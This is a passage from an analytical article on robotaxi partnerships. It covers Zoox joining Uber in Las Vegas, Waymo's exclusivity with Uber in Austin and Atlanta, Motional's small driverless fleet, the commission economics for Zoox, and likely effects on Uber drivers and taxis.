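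Neither company has committed to anything after May. Uber has said that the end of exclusivity will let it bring other robotaxi companies into Austin and Atlanta, and that it will be ready to do so. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) reported in November that Uber planned to keep offering Waymo rides while the agreement lasted. Waymo has discussed internally whether to leave its Uber agreements altogether, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo plans independent Austin and Atlanta robo-taxi entry in January 2028*.

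From January to May 2028, Austin and Atlanta will have roughly the arrangement that Las Vegas has now with Zoox, with one company's robotaxis on two competing apps. In Phoenix, that arrangement ended when Waymo took its cars back. The companies could still renew in Austin and Atlanta, since Uber said "at least", but Waymo has shown little interest in expanding the partnership. Between the Atlanta launch and July 2026, Waymo opened in six more cities with its own app and announced no new cities with Uber.

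### Disputes over cleaning, routes and lobbying

The two companies had also been quarrelling about the service. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Waymo had complained about how clean Uber kept the cars and how it planned their routes. Uber complained that it could not deploy the cars as it wanted. In May 2026, a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta, reportedly because of Uber's routing. Uber also wrote to Waymo about cars that had illegally passed school buses.

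These accounts come from unnamed people who probably have a side to defend, so they don't establish who was at fault. They do indicate that such partnerships can become strained when one company is blamed for the other's work. A dirty Waymo hurts Waymo's reputation even if Uber was supposed to clean it, and Uber may receive the complaint when a Waymo passes a stopped school bus, although Uber didn't write the software.

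Zoox has avoided part of this problem by doing its own cleaning and repairs, so it is responsible for a dirty car whichever app the passenger used. But Uber still decides which of its riders to match with a Zoox, and the two companies could disagree about that, as Uber and Waymo did about deployment.

The lobbying dispute between Uber and Waymo also matters to Zoox. In New Jersey, Uber proposed a three-year pilot in which human drivers would have to provide at least 85% of the trips on any platform that offered robotaxis. Uber could easily meet that requirement, but Waymo's and Zoox's own apps could not, because they have no human drivers. Waymo favoured high licence fees for new robotaxi operators, which a company of its size could pay more easily than a newcomer. Zoox has no announced plans for New Jersey, but if other states adopted Uber's proposal, Zoox would need a partner like Uber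 to operate there.

### Motional's two starts in Las Vegas

Motional began working with Uber in Las Vegas before Zoox did. Motional and Uber signed a 10-year framework agreement in 2022, after Motional's cars had made Uber Eats deliveries in Los Angeles. The cars began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas late that year, with a safety driver in each car.

Aptiv, the car-parts company that founded Motional with Hyundai in 2020, stopped funding it in early 2024. Hyundai invested another $1 billion and took majority ownership. In May, Motional cut about 40% of its staff. It dropped its commercial plans while it rebuilt its driving software, according to AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), another of that site's machine-written digests.

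Motional's cars returned to the Uber app on 13 March 2026 with an operator behind the wheel. Uber and Motional promised to remove the operator by the end of the year and did so on 2 December.

The driverless service is still very small. AiSeek reported that fewer than two dozen cars were available to Uber riders at the start, and Dnistran described the fleet as a handful in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. The cars run from noon to 10 p.m. daily, so they miss the late-night hours when much of the Strip is still busy. They don't use highways or serve the airport.

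Motional told Dnistran it wanted hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026. That target includes test cars, so the number carrying Uber passengers may be smaller. Motional expects to expand in Las Vegas in 2027, but faster growth depends on cheaper sensors and computers and on a new vehicle it plans to develop with Hyundai. Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, expects the group to catch up with the leaders in autonomous driving within two years, according to *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (Nam, 2026).

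Motional's driving record is even less informative about its safety than Zoox's is. Motional reports more than a million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, but that total includes miles with an operator aboard, and the company has not said how many were driverless.

### A Motional or a Zoox

An Uber rider in Las Vegas who requests UberX, Comfort, Electric or Comfort Electric may get a Motional robotaxi, a Zoox robotaxi or an ordinary car with a driver. Wait & Save can also bring a Zoox, but it is not on the list of ride types for Motional. Neither robotaxi costs extra, and riders can't request one company's robotaxi over the other's. Uber has not explained how it chooses when cars from both companies are nearby.

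Motional's car is a Hyundai Ioniq 5, an electric crossover with a steering wheel, pedals and ordinary doors. It meets the federal safety standards, so Motional needs no exemption and, unlike Zoox, faces no federal limit on the size of its fleet.

The Ioniq 5 has normal car seats, and passengers may well have ridden in the model before. Touchscreens show the route and what the sensors have detected, and passengers can switch the spoken instructions between English, Spanish, French and Korean. The Ioniq 5 would suit people with luggage better than a Zoox because it has an ordinary boot, but this matters less while Motional doesn't go to the airport.

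Motional's pickup points in March included the ride-hailing zones at Resorts World and Encore at Wynn, the Westgate resort, downtown kerbs and Town Square, a shopping district near the airport. Zoox also serves Resorts World and downtown. None of the three resorts Motional named belongs to MGM, which has chosen Uber and Zoox as its partners for ride-hailing and robotaxis. Motional might get access to MGM's pickup zones through Uber, but coverage of the MGM agreement mentions only Zoox's cars.

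Uber and Motional depend on each other more than Uber and Zoox do. TechSpot noted that Motional's passengers in Las Vegas can reach its cars only through Uber. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, presents this as a benefit because people can ride the way they are used to. The arrangement saves Motional the cost of attracting its own customers, but if Uber offered worse terms or sent it fewer riders, Motional would have no other quick way to find passengers. Uber gets a robotaxi partner in the city that can't direct its passengers to a rival app.

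### The three arrangements compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | Waymo in Austin and Atlanta | Motional in Las Vegas | Zoox in Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the cars | Waymo | Not announced, presumably Motional or Hyundai | Zoox |
| Who maintains them | Uber | Not announced | Zoox |
| Robotaxi company's own app | Not in these cities until January 2028 | None | Yes |
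| Exclusivity | Waymo rides only on Uber, and no other robotaxis on Uber there, until January 2028 | Rides only on Uber, but Uber also lists Zoox | Rides on two apps, and Uber also lists Motional |
| Vehicle | Converted passenger car, a Jaguar I-Pace at launch | Converted Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Purpose-built robotaxi |
| Status | Driverless, with hundreds of cars | Driverless since 2 December, with fewer than two dozen cars | Driverless, on Uber since 16 November |

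Uber and Waymo's exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta means that Waymo can't sell rides there itself and Uber can't add other robotaxis. The Zoox agreement has neither restriction in Las Vegas, since Zoox has its own app and Uber also lists Motional.

Judging by the public terms, Zoox's arrangement is the loosest of the three. Zoox gives up less than Waymo did, but Uber has also promised less. Uber hasn't agreed to run depots for Zoox or to keep other robotaxis out of the city, and it began offering a driverless competitor 16 days after Zoox joined the app.

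### Uber's other partners

By the middle of 2026, Uber had agreements with more than a dozen autonomous vehicle companies, including Avride, Baidu, WeRide, Nuro, Lucid and Zoox. Its executives have said that most of these partnerships won't start or grow to any scale for at least a few more years. *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that autonomous cars were available on Uber in seven cities in August, and that the company still expected to reach as many as 15 by the end of the year. Those figures include services whose cars still had operators, as Motional's did in August. By early December, three of Uber's partners, Waymo, Zoox and Motional, were carrying its passengers without a driver in the United States.

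Uber's plans for Lucid robotaxis could affect Zoox directly. Uber planned to start rides in Lucid cars in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area before the end of 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive. If that service starts on time, the Uber app in Los Angeles will already offer another robotaxi when Zoox joins it in 2027. Uber has a much larger part in building the Lucid fleet than it has in building Zoox's, and it intends to obtain up to 20,000 of the Lucid cars. It has also ordered 10,000 robotaxis from the carmaker Rivian, with an option on 40,000 more, for use from 2028.

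### Waymo's own service in Las Vegas

Waymo competes with both Uber and Zoox in Las Vegas, where it takes bookings through its own app rather than Uber's. It opened to the public there on 14 September 2026, five weeks after Zoox began charging fares and two months before Zoox appeared on Uber. The service was Waymo's first in Nevada, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*.

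At launch, Waymo's service area ran along the Strip as far north as Sahara Avenue, and from the edge of Spring Valley in the west to Winchester in the east, according to *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026). That includes streets well away from the casinos, so the service could be useful to residents as well as visitors. Downtown and the Arts District, where Uber riders can get a Zoox, are north of Sahara Avenue and were not included. Most of Waymo's cars in the city are Ojais, a newer model that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for the company.

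Zoox's lead at the airport lasted about seven weeks. McCarthy (2026) reported in *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* that Waymo was expanding there too by 22 October. Waymo already had experience with airport trips in Phoenix and San Francisco. Visitors who want a driverless car from the airport to the Strip can now try Waymo's app as well as Zoox's.

Waymo's greatest advantage is the number of cars it could send. Its Nevada permit allows 1,000 cars, ten times as many as Zoox's permit, and the company had almost 4,500 driverless cars across the country in November. Moving a few hundred of them to Las Vegas would give it a larger fleet there than Zoox has in all its cities. Waymo hasn't announced how many cars it has in Las Vegas.

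Many visitors will also arrive with Waymo's app already on their phones, because Waymo operates in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, which all send many weekend visitors to Las Vegas. Zoox's app is useful at home only to the relatively few people who live where Zoox runs. Being on Uber partly makes up for this, because visitors who have never heard of Zoox can still ride in one of its robotaxis.

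Tesla may make the competition even harder. Its website lists Las Vegas among its next destinations, and Nevada has approved its permit. Tesla already runs driverless Model Ys in five cities in Texas and three in Florida, so it could start in Las Vegas with Model Ys without waiting for the Cybercab.

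## What the deal means for Zoox, Uber and drivers

When someone books in Zoox's own app, Zoox keeps the whole fare and deals with the passenger directly. It gives up part of the fare and some of that direct contact on rides booked through Uber. In return, it reaches people who might never open the Zoox app, which matters in a city that depends on visitors.

### Why Zoox wants Uber's customers

About 40% of Uber's US riders take trips outside their home city, according to Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026), a paper for investors. Those who visit Las Vegas already have the app, with a payment card in it, while Zoox has to persuade them to download another app for a stay of a few days. Uber also told investors that members of Uber One, its paid plan with better prices and service, account for more than 35% of its US ride bookings. These members have little reason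 to use another service.

In exchange for this access, Zoox pays Uber a commission and gives up some of its direct relationship with the customer. Uber takes the booking and the payment, and since early December it has been able to send the same rider a driverless Motional car on their next trip. Zoox designed its own service to encourage repeat rides. For example, Axios described a feature called ZooxCast that lets riders pair a phone once, after which every Zoox they hail recognises them.

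Zoox has one advantage over other suppliers, because its car is easy to tell apart from an ordinary Uber. Someone who enjoys the ride may look up the Zoox app afterwards. But they may find that Zoox charges more than they paid on Uber, which would discourage them from switching.

### Uber's claim of 30% more trips

Uber's main argument to robotaxi companies is that autonomous cars on its network make about 30% more trips a day than those on standalone apps. Invezz's *Amazon Zoox taps Uber platform to accelerate robotaxi rollout* repeated the figure when Uber and Zoox announced their deal, but did not mention that Uber had compared cars in different cities.

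Uber made the estimate itself, for the last quarter of 2025. It compared the cars on its app in Austin and Atlanta with a weighted average for San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. For those three cities it used filings with California's regulator, third-party data and outside reports. Khosrowshahi called this "publicly available data" in Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), but the investor paper omits the weights and trip counts, so readers can't repeat the calculation.

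Two other figures in the paper make the claim look weaker. Uber estimated that robotaxis in Los Angeles made about half as many trips a day as those in San Francisco, and that robotaxis on its own network in Austin and Atlanta made more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles. The cars on Uber were therefore roughly as busy as those in San Francisco, which were not on Uber, or somewhat busier. Much of the 30% advantage must come from the comparison with Los Angeles and perhaps Phoenix.

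Uber could fairly argue that matching San Francisco is an achievement, because that city is denser and richer and its trips are shorter. Waymo supplied the cars in Austin and Atlanta and most of those in the other three cities, so differences in technology probably explain little of the gap. But a few hundred cars in the busiest part of Austin are easier to keep occupied than a larger fleet spread across Los Angeles. Uber says, however, that its results held steady as it added cars and enlarged the service areas. Trip counts are also an imperfect measure of income, since a car that makes fewer, longer trips may earn just as much.

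Phoenix would have allowed a better test because Waymo offered rides there on both its own app and Uber's until May 2026. Uber could have compared similar cars in the same city, but in its February figures it counted Phoenix only as a standalone market.

Las Vegas could provide an even better test because the same Zoox cars serve both apps. Zoox could compare trips per car before and after 16 November, allowing for the season and for changes to its service, such as the longer hours it had just introduced. Focal News' *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026) reported on 15 November that the cars now ran from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m.

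### Where the extra trips would come from

Zoox reports riders, not trips, so its utilisation can only be estimated roughly. In the spring and early summer of 2026, it carried nearly 5,000 riders a day in about 100 cars, or close to 50 per car. If the average party was two or three people, each car made 16 to 24 trips a day. The rides were free, so paid utilisation may be lower. Khosrowshahi said in Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the number of daily trips per autonomous car on Uber's network is often between the mid-20s and low 30s.

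Zoox's cars have time for more trips, mostly in the quiet hours. If each trip takes half an hour, including the drive to the passenger, 20 trips take up 10 hours of a 21-hour day and 26 take up 13. On a busy Saturday night, Zoox riders already wait a long time, and an Uber booking would just take a car from someone using the Zoox app.

S&P Global (2026) pointed out that every robotaxi is likely to drive empty between fares and face hours of low demand, though Uber's data may help it manage both. Uber's size helps more while the robotaxi fleet is small. Suppose Uber gets 2,000 requests an hour in Zoox's service area at the peak of the week. If demand fell to 5% of peak in the quietest hours, as Uber reports for Austin, it would get 100. That would keep 50 cars busy at two trips an hour if Uber sent them every request, but a fleet of 500 would need 1,000 requests. Uber's 30% figure may therefore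 shrink as fleets grow, even if it is right for today's.

### How much commission Zoox can afford

Suppose a Zoox car makes 20 trips a day on its own and 26 through Uber, which is 30% more, at the same average fare. If Uber keeps a share *c* of each fare, Zoox earns more only if

26 × (1 − *c*) > 20, or *c* < 1 − 1/1.3, which is about 23%.

At $15 a trip, the car brings in $300 a day without Uber and $390 through Uber. Zoox earns more through Uber if Uber keeps less than $90 of the $390.

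The six extra trips also add costs for electricity, cleaning, tyres and remote assistance. If these come to $3 a trip, or $18 in total, Uber can keep at most $72, or about 18%.

This assumes that Uber supplies every passenger, as it does for Waymo in Austin and Atlanta. Zoox keeps its own app, so whether it gains from the deal depends on how many of its customers move to Uber. If none do, Zoox pays commission on only the six new trips and gains even if Uber takes most of the fare. If half of them move, Zoox pays commission on 16 trips, of which six are new.

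The fares also differ. A trip that costs $15 on UberX would cost about $19.50 at the middle of Zoox's price range. Many of the riders Uber matches with a Zoox will probably pay the UberX fare, since UberX makes up around 65% of Uber's trips worldwide.

The table gives the highest commission at which Zoox still breaks even, with 26 trips a day in every case.

| Own-app trips that move to Uber | Same $15 fare, no extra costs | Same $15 fare, $3 for each extra trip | $19.50 on Zoox, $15 on Uber, $3 for each extra trip |
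|---|---|---|---|
| None of 20 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 of 20 | 55% | 44% | 30% |
| 10 of 20 | 38% | 30% | 11% |
| All 20 | 23% | 18% | Zoox loses money at any commission |

The last column shows how much Zoox depends on keeping its own riders. When Zoox charges 30% more on its own app than on Uber, it needs 30% more trips through Uber just to make up for the lower fares, even before commission. The lower price on Uber also works against Zoox because some of its regular customers will try Uber if they learn that they might get the same car for less.

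The deal could also turn out better for Zoox. Some Uber riders may switch to the Zoox app to be certain of getting a Zoox robotaxi, and Zoox would pay no commission on those trips. Zoox may also have negotiated a fixed payment per trip or per mile, in which case Uber would bear the cost of its lower fares.

The revenue split isn't public, and Uber's accounts allow only a crude comparison. Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) put its revenue at $14.2 billion on bookings of $58 billion, or about 24%. That figure includes food delivery and freight as well as rides, so it isn't the commission on a robotaxi trip. Khosrowshahi told analysts in February that Uber introduces new products, including autonomous rides, at lower margins than UberX and improves the margins over time. Zoox may therefore have good terms now and face a higher commission when the contract comes up for renewal.

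### Zoox's costs and Amazon's commitment

Zoox had roughly 50 cars in Las Vegas in August. If each made six extra trips a day at $15 a trip, they would bring in about $1.6 million a year before Uber's share. Levinson expects Zoox to spend far more than that on growth. His figure of "double-digit billions" means at least $10 billion, more than eight times what Amazon reportedly paid for the company.

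Zoox does nearly everything itself, so it has to spread the cost of doing so over a very large number of trips. Suppose it spends $10 billion and each car makes 26 trips a day for its expected life of five years. With 5,000 cars, the most its federal exemption allows, the spending comes to about $42 a trip, far more than a normal fare on the Strip. With 50,000 cars, or five years of the output it hopes for in Hayward, it falls to about $4. At 20 trips a day, the figures are about $55 and $5.50. These figures are not a forecast, because a larger fleet would cost more in total, but they show that fleet size matters much more to Zoox than whether each car makes 20 or 26 trips a day.

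Extra demand from Uber becomes more valuable as Zoox's fleet grows, because Zoox would have trouble filling thousands of cars from its own app. The Las Vegas service lets Zoox find out how much Uber's customers like the car before it builds that many.

Amazon has so far been willing to wait. Levinson said Amazon understood the project would take more time and money than Zoox had projected. But the "double-digit billions" figure is his, and Amazon did not respond when Axios asked about it. Amazon is also spending heavily on data centres, chips and power for artificial intelligence. Zoox has to compete with those projects for money, which would be harder after a few years of disappointing income.

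### What Uber gets

Uber gets another robotaxi company on its app at little cost, since Amazon pays for the cars and Zoox looks after them. This is unusual for Uber, which expects to commit more than $10 billion over the coming years to stakes in its partners, charging sites and depots, and vehicle orders. Uber also uses hundreds of its own cars to collect driving data for robotaxi developers.

The deal also helps Uber persuade investors that it has a future. In March, Bloomberg News said the deal could be "fresh validation" of Uber's plan to bring many companies' robotaxis together on one app. Zoox is a particularly useful example because it chose to join even though it has a wealthy owner and its own app.

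Uber expects other developers to do the same. It told investors in August that companies' own apps and Uber would coexist, as direct sales and booking sites do in travel. A hotel may prefer guests to book directly, but it will pay a commission to fill a room that would otherwise stay empty. Zoox is in a similar position on a quiet Monday, but on a Saturday night it may pay Uber a commission for rides it would have sold through its own app anyway.

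### Whether Uber can stay in the middle

Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak raised the main objection with Khosrowshahi in February. Technologies that need a lot of capital often end up with one or two dominant companies, and safety might push robotaxis the same way. A dominant company would have little need for Uber.

Khosrowshahi replied that the car industry has many manufacturers, that several companies have built working driving systems, and that the chipmaker Nvidia is developing one it can supply to others. He argued that connecting so many suppliers to passengers will be a large business. Uber says its partners have committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network.

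Uber expects to have only 700 autonomous vehicles on its app by the end of 2026, according to *Uber Earnings* (Szumski, 2026), an analyst's note for the research firm Morningstar. Waymo alone had almost 4,500 driverless cars in November, and some of the 700 are Waymo's. A large number of developers won't help Uber much if one of them has most of the cars and prefers its own app.

Szumski wanted Uber to rely on partnerships like the one with Zoox, in which another company owns the cars. He worried that Uber was more likely to have to finance and own robotaxis because Waymo was entering new cities alone. Uber would then become less like a booking service and more like a fleet operator, and it would lose money when cars sat idle. He also thought driver shortages abroad could force Uber to adopt robotaxis before they make financial sense.

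Transport Topics reported similar doubts among investors in August. When an analyst asked about Waymo that month, Khosrowshahi called it "a very, very important partner" but said Uber did not want to depend on one company. Zoox and Motional reduce that dependence in Las Vegas.

Uber's best evidence against the sceptics is that its share of the ride-hailing market rose over the past year in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, where it competes with Waymo. But Uber's prices also fell more in Los Angeles and San Francisco than in most of the country, which it put down to savings on insurance, so it may have gained customers by charging less. Uber can also afford to lose some big-city business, since its 20 largest US cities bring in only about a quarter of its US profits.

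The Zoox deal doesn't settle the argument, because Zoox joined Uber when it had about 100 cars and few customers outside a handful of cities. Waymo also joined with a small fleet and later chose to expand on its own. Uber will have a stronger case if Zoox is still on the app once it has thousands of cars and enough customers that it could leave.

### What the earnings data show

Both companies' plans depend on robotaxis doing work that people do now. Uber acknowledged in *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy*, a policy paper published in June 2026, that autonomous vehicles "could also mean less work for many drivers over the long run".

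| Place | What Uber reported about drivers | How robotaxis reach riders |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and Los Angeles | In 2025, drivers had passengers for less of their time and earned less per hour | Through the robotaxi companies' own apps |
| Austin and Atlanta | In February 2026, more drivers and higher average hourly earnings than a year before | Through Uber |
| Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix | In June 2026, more trips and "consistent" earnings | Through Uber, and in Phoenix also through Waymo's app |

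Uber concludes that drivers do better when robotaxis share an app with them. It has an interest in that conclusion because it wants governments to favour mixed networks like its own. In the paper, Uber does not say how far earnings fell in California or adjust for other causes.

Growth in the number of drivers is another likely cause. Uber told investors in February that trip growth in San Francisco had accelerated during 2025 and was faster than in the rest of the country. If trips were rising while drivers had less to do, drivers' total hours on the app must have grown even faster than trips, unless trips got much shorter. The extra drivers could have lowered hourly earnings even without robotaxis, though robotaxis may have made things worse by taking trips that would have kept those drivers busy. Uber's figures can't separate the two effects.

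The better results in Austin and Atlanta have a similar problem. Those cities had a few hundred robotaxis between them, while Waymo has more than 1,400 in California. Drivers may have done better because Uber shared out the work, or because there were fewer robotaxis. An average can also hide losses for some drivers, such as those who mainly work downtown.

Uber also estimated that one autonomous vehicle in California does the work of about four drivers. That is fewer than four full-time jobs, because most drivers work part-time. Worldwide, 61% of Uber's drivers and couriers use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week. Four people working 20 hours each would work 80 hours in total, equivalent to two full-time jobs. A Zoox in Las Vegas is available for up to 147 hours a week.

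The evidence on fares is mixed. Uber estimated that robotaxi rides in late 2025 cost about 20% less than UberX in Los Angeles but at least 15% more in San Francisco. Uber concedes in its policy paper that robotaxis have not yet made rides cheaper. If robotaxi rides do become cheaper, drivers will have to compete with lower fares as well as more cars.

### Drivers and taxis in Las Vegas

There is very little evidence from Las Vegas itself. In March 2026, The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, a newsletter for drivers, noted that some drivers there reported lower fares, but attributed this to fewer tourists. Zoox was still giving free rides then, and neither Waymo nor Uber had a driverless service in the city.

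The drop in tourism will make any later effect on drivers' earnings hard to measure. Zoox, Waymo and Motional began or expanded driverless services between August and December, so a fall in earnings over those months could have several causes. Researchers would need to compare drivers' pay by hour and by neighbourhood, inside and outside the robotaxi service areas. Uber has that information for its own drivers and says it plans to support research on individual markets.

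For now, the effect of the Zoox deal must be small. If the six extra trips per car each day in the example all came from human drivers, 50 cars would take 300 trips a day from them. At Uber's ratio of four drivers to a car, those 50 cars could do the work of about 200 part-time drivers, counting the trips the cars make for Zoox's own customers. The 1,000 cars that Uber's Nevada permit allows could do the work of 4,000 drivers, and the 7,000 that the state approved for three companies in August could do the work of 28,000. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the companies run every car they are allowed, that the ratio from California applies in Nevada, and that every robotaxi passenger would otherwise have hired a driver.

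Many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber or walked, so Las Vegas taxi companies go too far when they argue that every one is a passenger they have lost. But the companies have particular reason to worry, because robotaxis concentrate on the Strip and the airport, where visitors are easiest to find, and taxi companies can't cut their regulated fares to compete. Uber drivers can move to the suburbs, which robotaxis don't yet serve, though trips there may pay less.

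The deal could also change when drivers work. To keep a Zoox busy on a Monday afternoon, Uber has to give it requests that would otherwise go to human drivers. Someone who drives only on Friday and Saturday nights may hardly notice, but a full-time driver who relies on weekday trips could lose a good part of the week's income, even if average earnings per hour stay the same.

Uber responds that a network combining drivers and robotaxis needs fewer robotaxis and can add them gradually, which gives drivers time to adapt. This is plausible while drivers cover peak demand, but adding robotaxis gradually only slows the loss of drivers' work. Uber alone also can't set the pace in Las Vegas, because Waymo and Tesla can add cars there without it.

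### Forecasts and new jobs

Andrew Macdonald, a senior Uber executive, is "almost certain" that Uber will have more drivers in ten years than it does now. He told a conference that people would give up their own cars and take more rides, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber's Robotaxis Are 99% Busier Than Human Drivers*. He also expected robotaxis to handle a large share of trips in city centres, and said the change would feel abrupt to some people. Both predictions could come true if the number of drivers grows worldwide but falls on the Strip, which would be little comfort to drivers in Las Vegas.

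Robotaxis also create jobs in cleaning, charging, repairs and remote assistance, but Uber says in its policy paper that these are unlikely to absorb most of the affected drivers. If one car does the work of two full-time drivers, Zoox would need to employ two other full-time workers per car to replace the lost jobs, and it would then save little on wages. Zoox is also automating some depot work, for example by using cameras inside the car to check whether it needs cleaning before the next ride.

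The new jobs may not suit the people who lose work. Many drivers choose Uber because they can work for a few hours whenever they like, while a depot or remote assistance centre needs people at set times and in a particular place. Zoox's remote staff work in the United States but not necessarily in Nevada, and its factory is in California. Depot jobs are the most likely to go to people in Las Vegas, because the cars need cleaning and repairs there.
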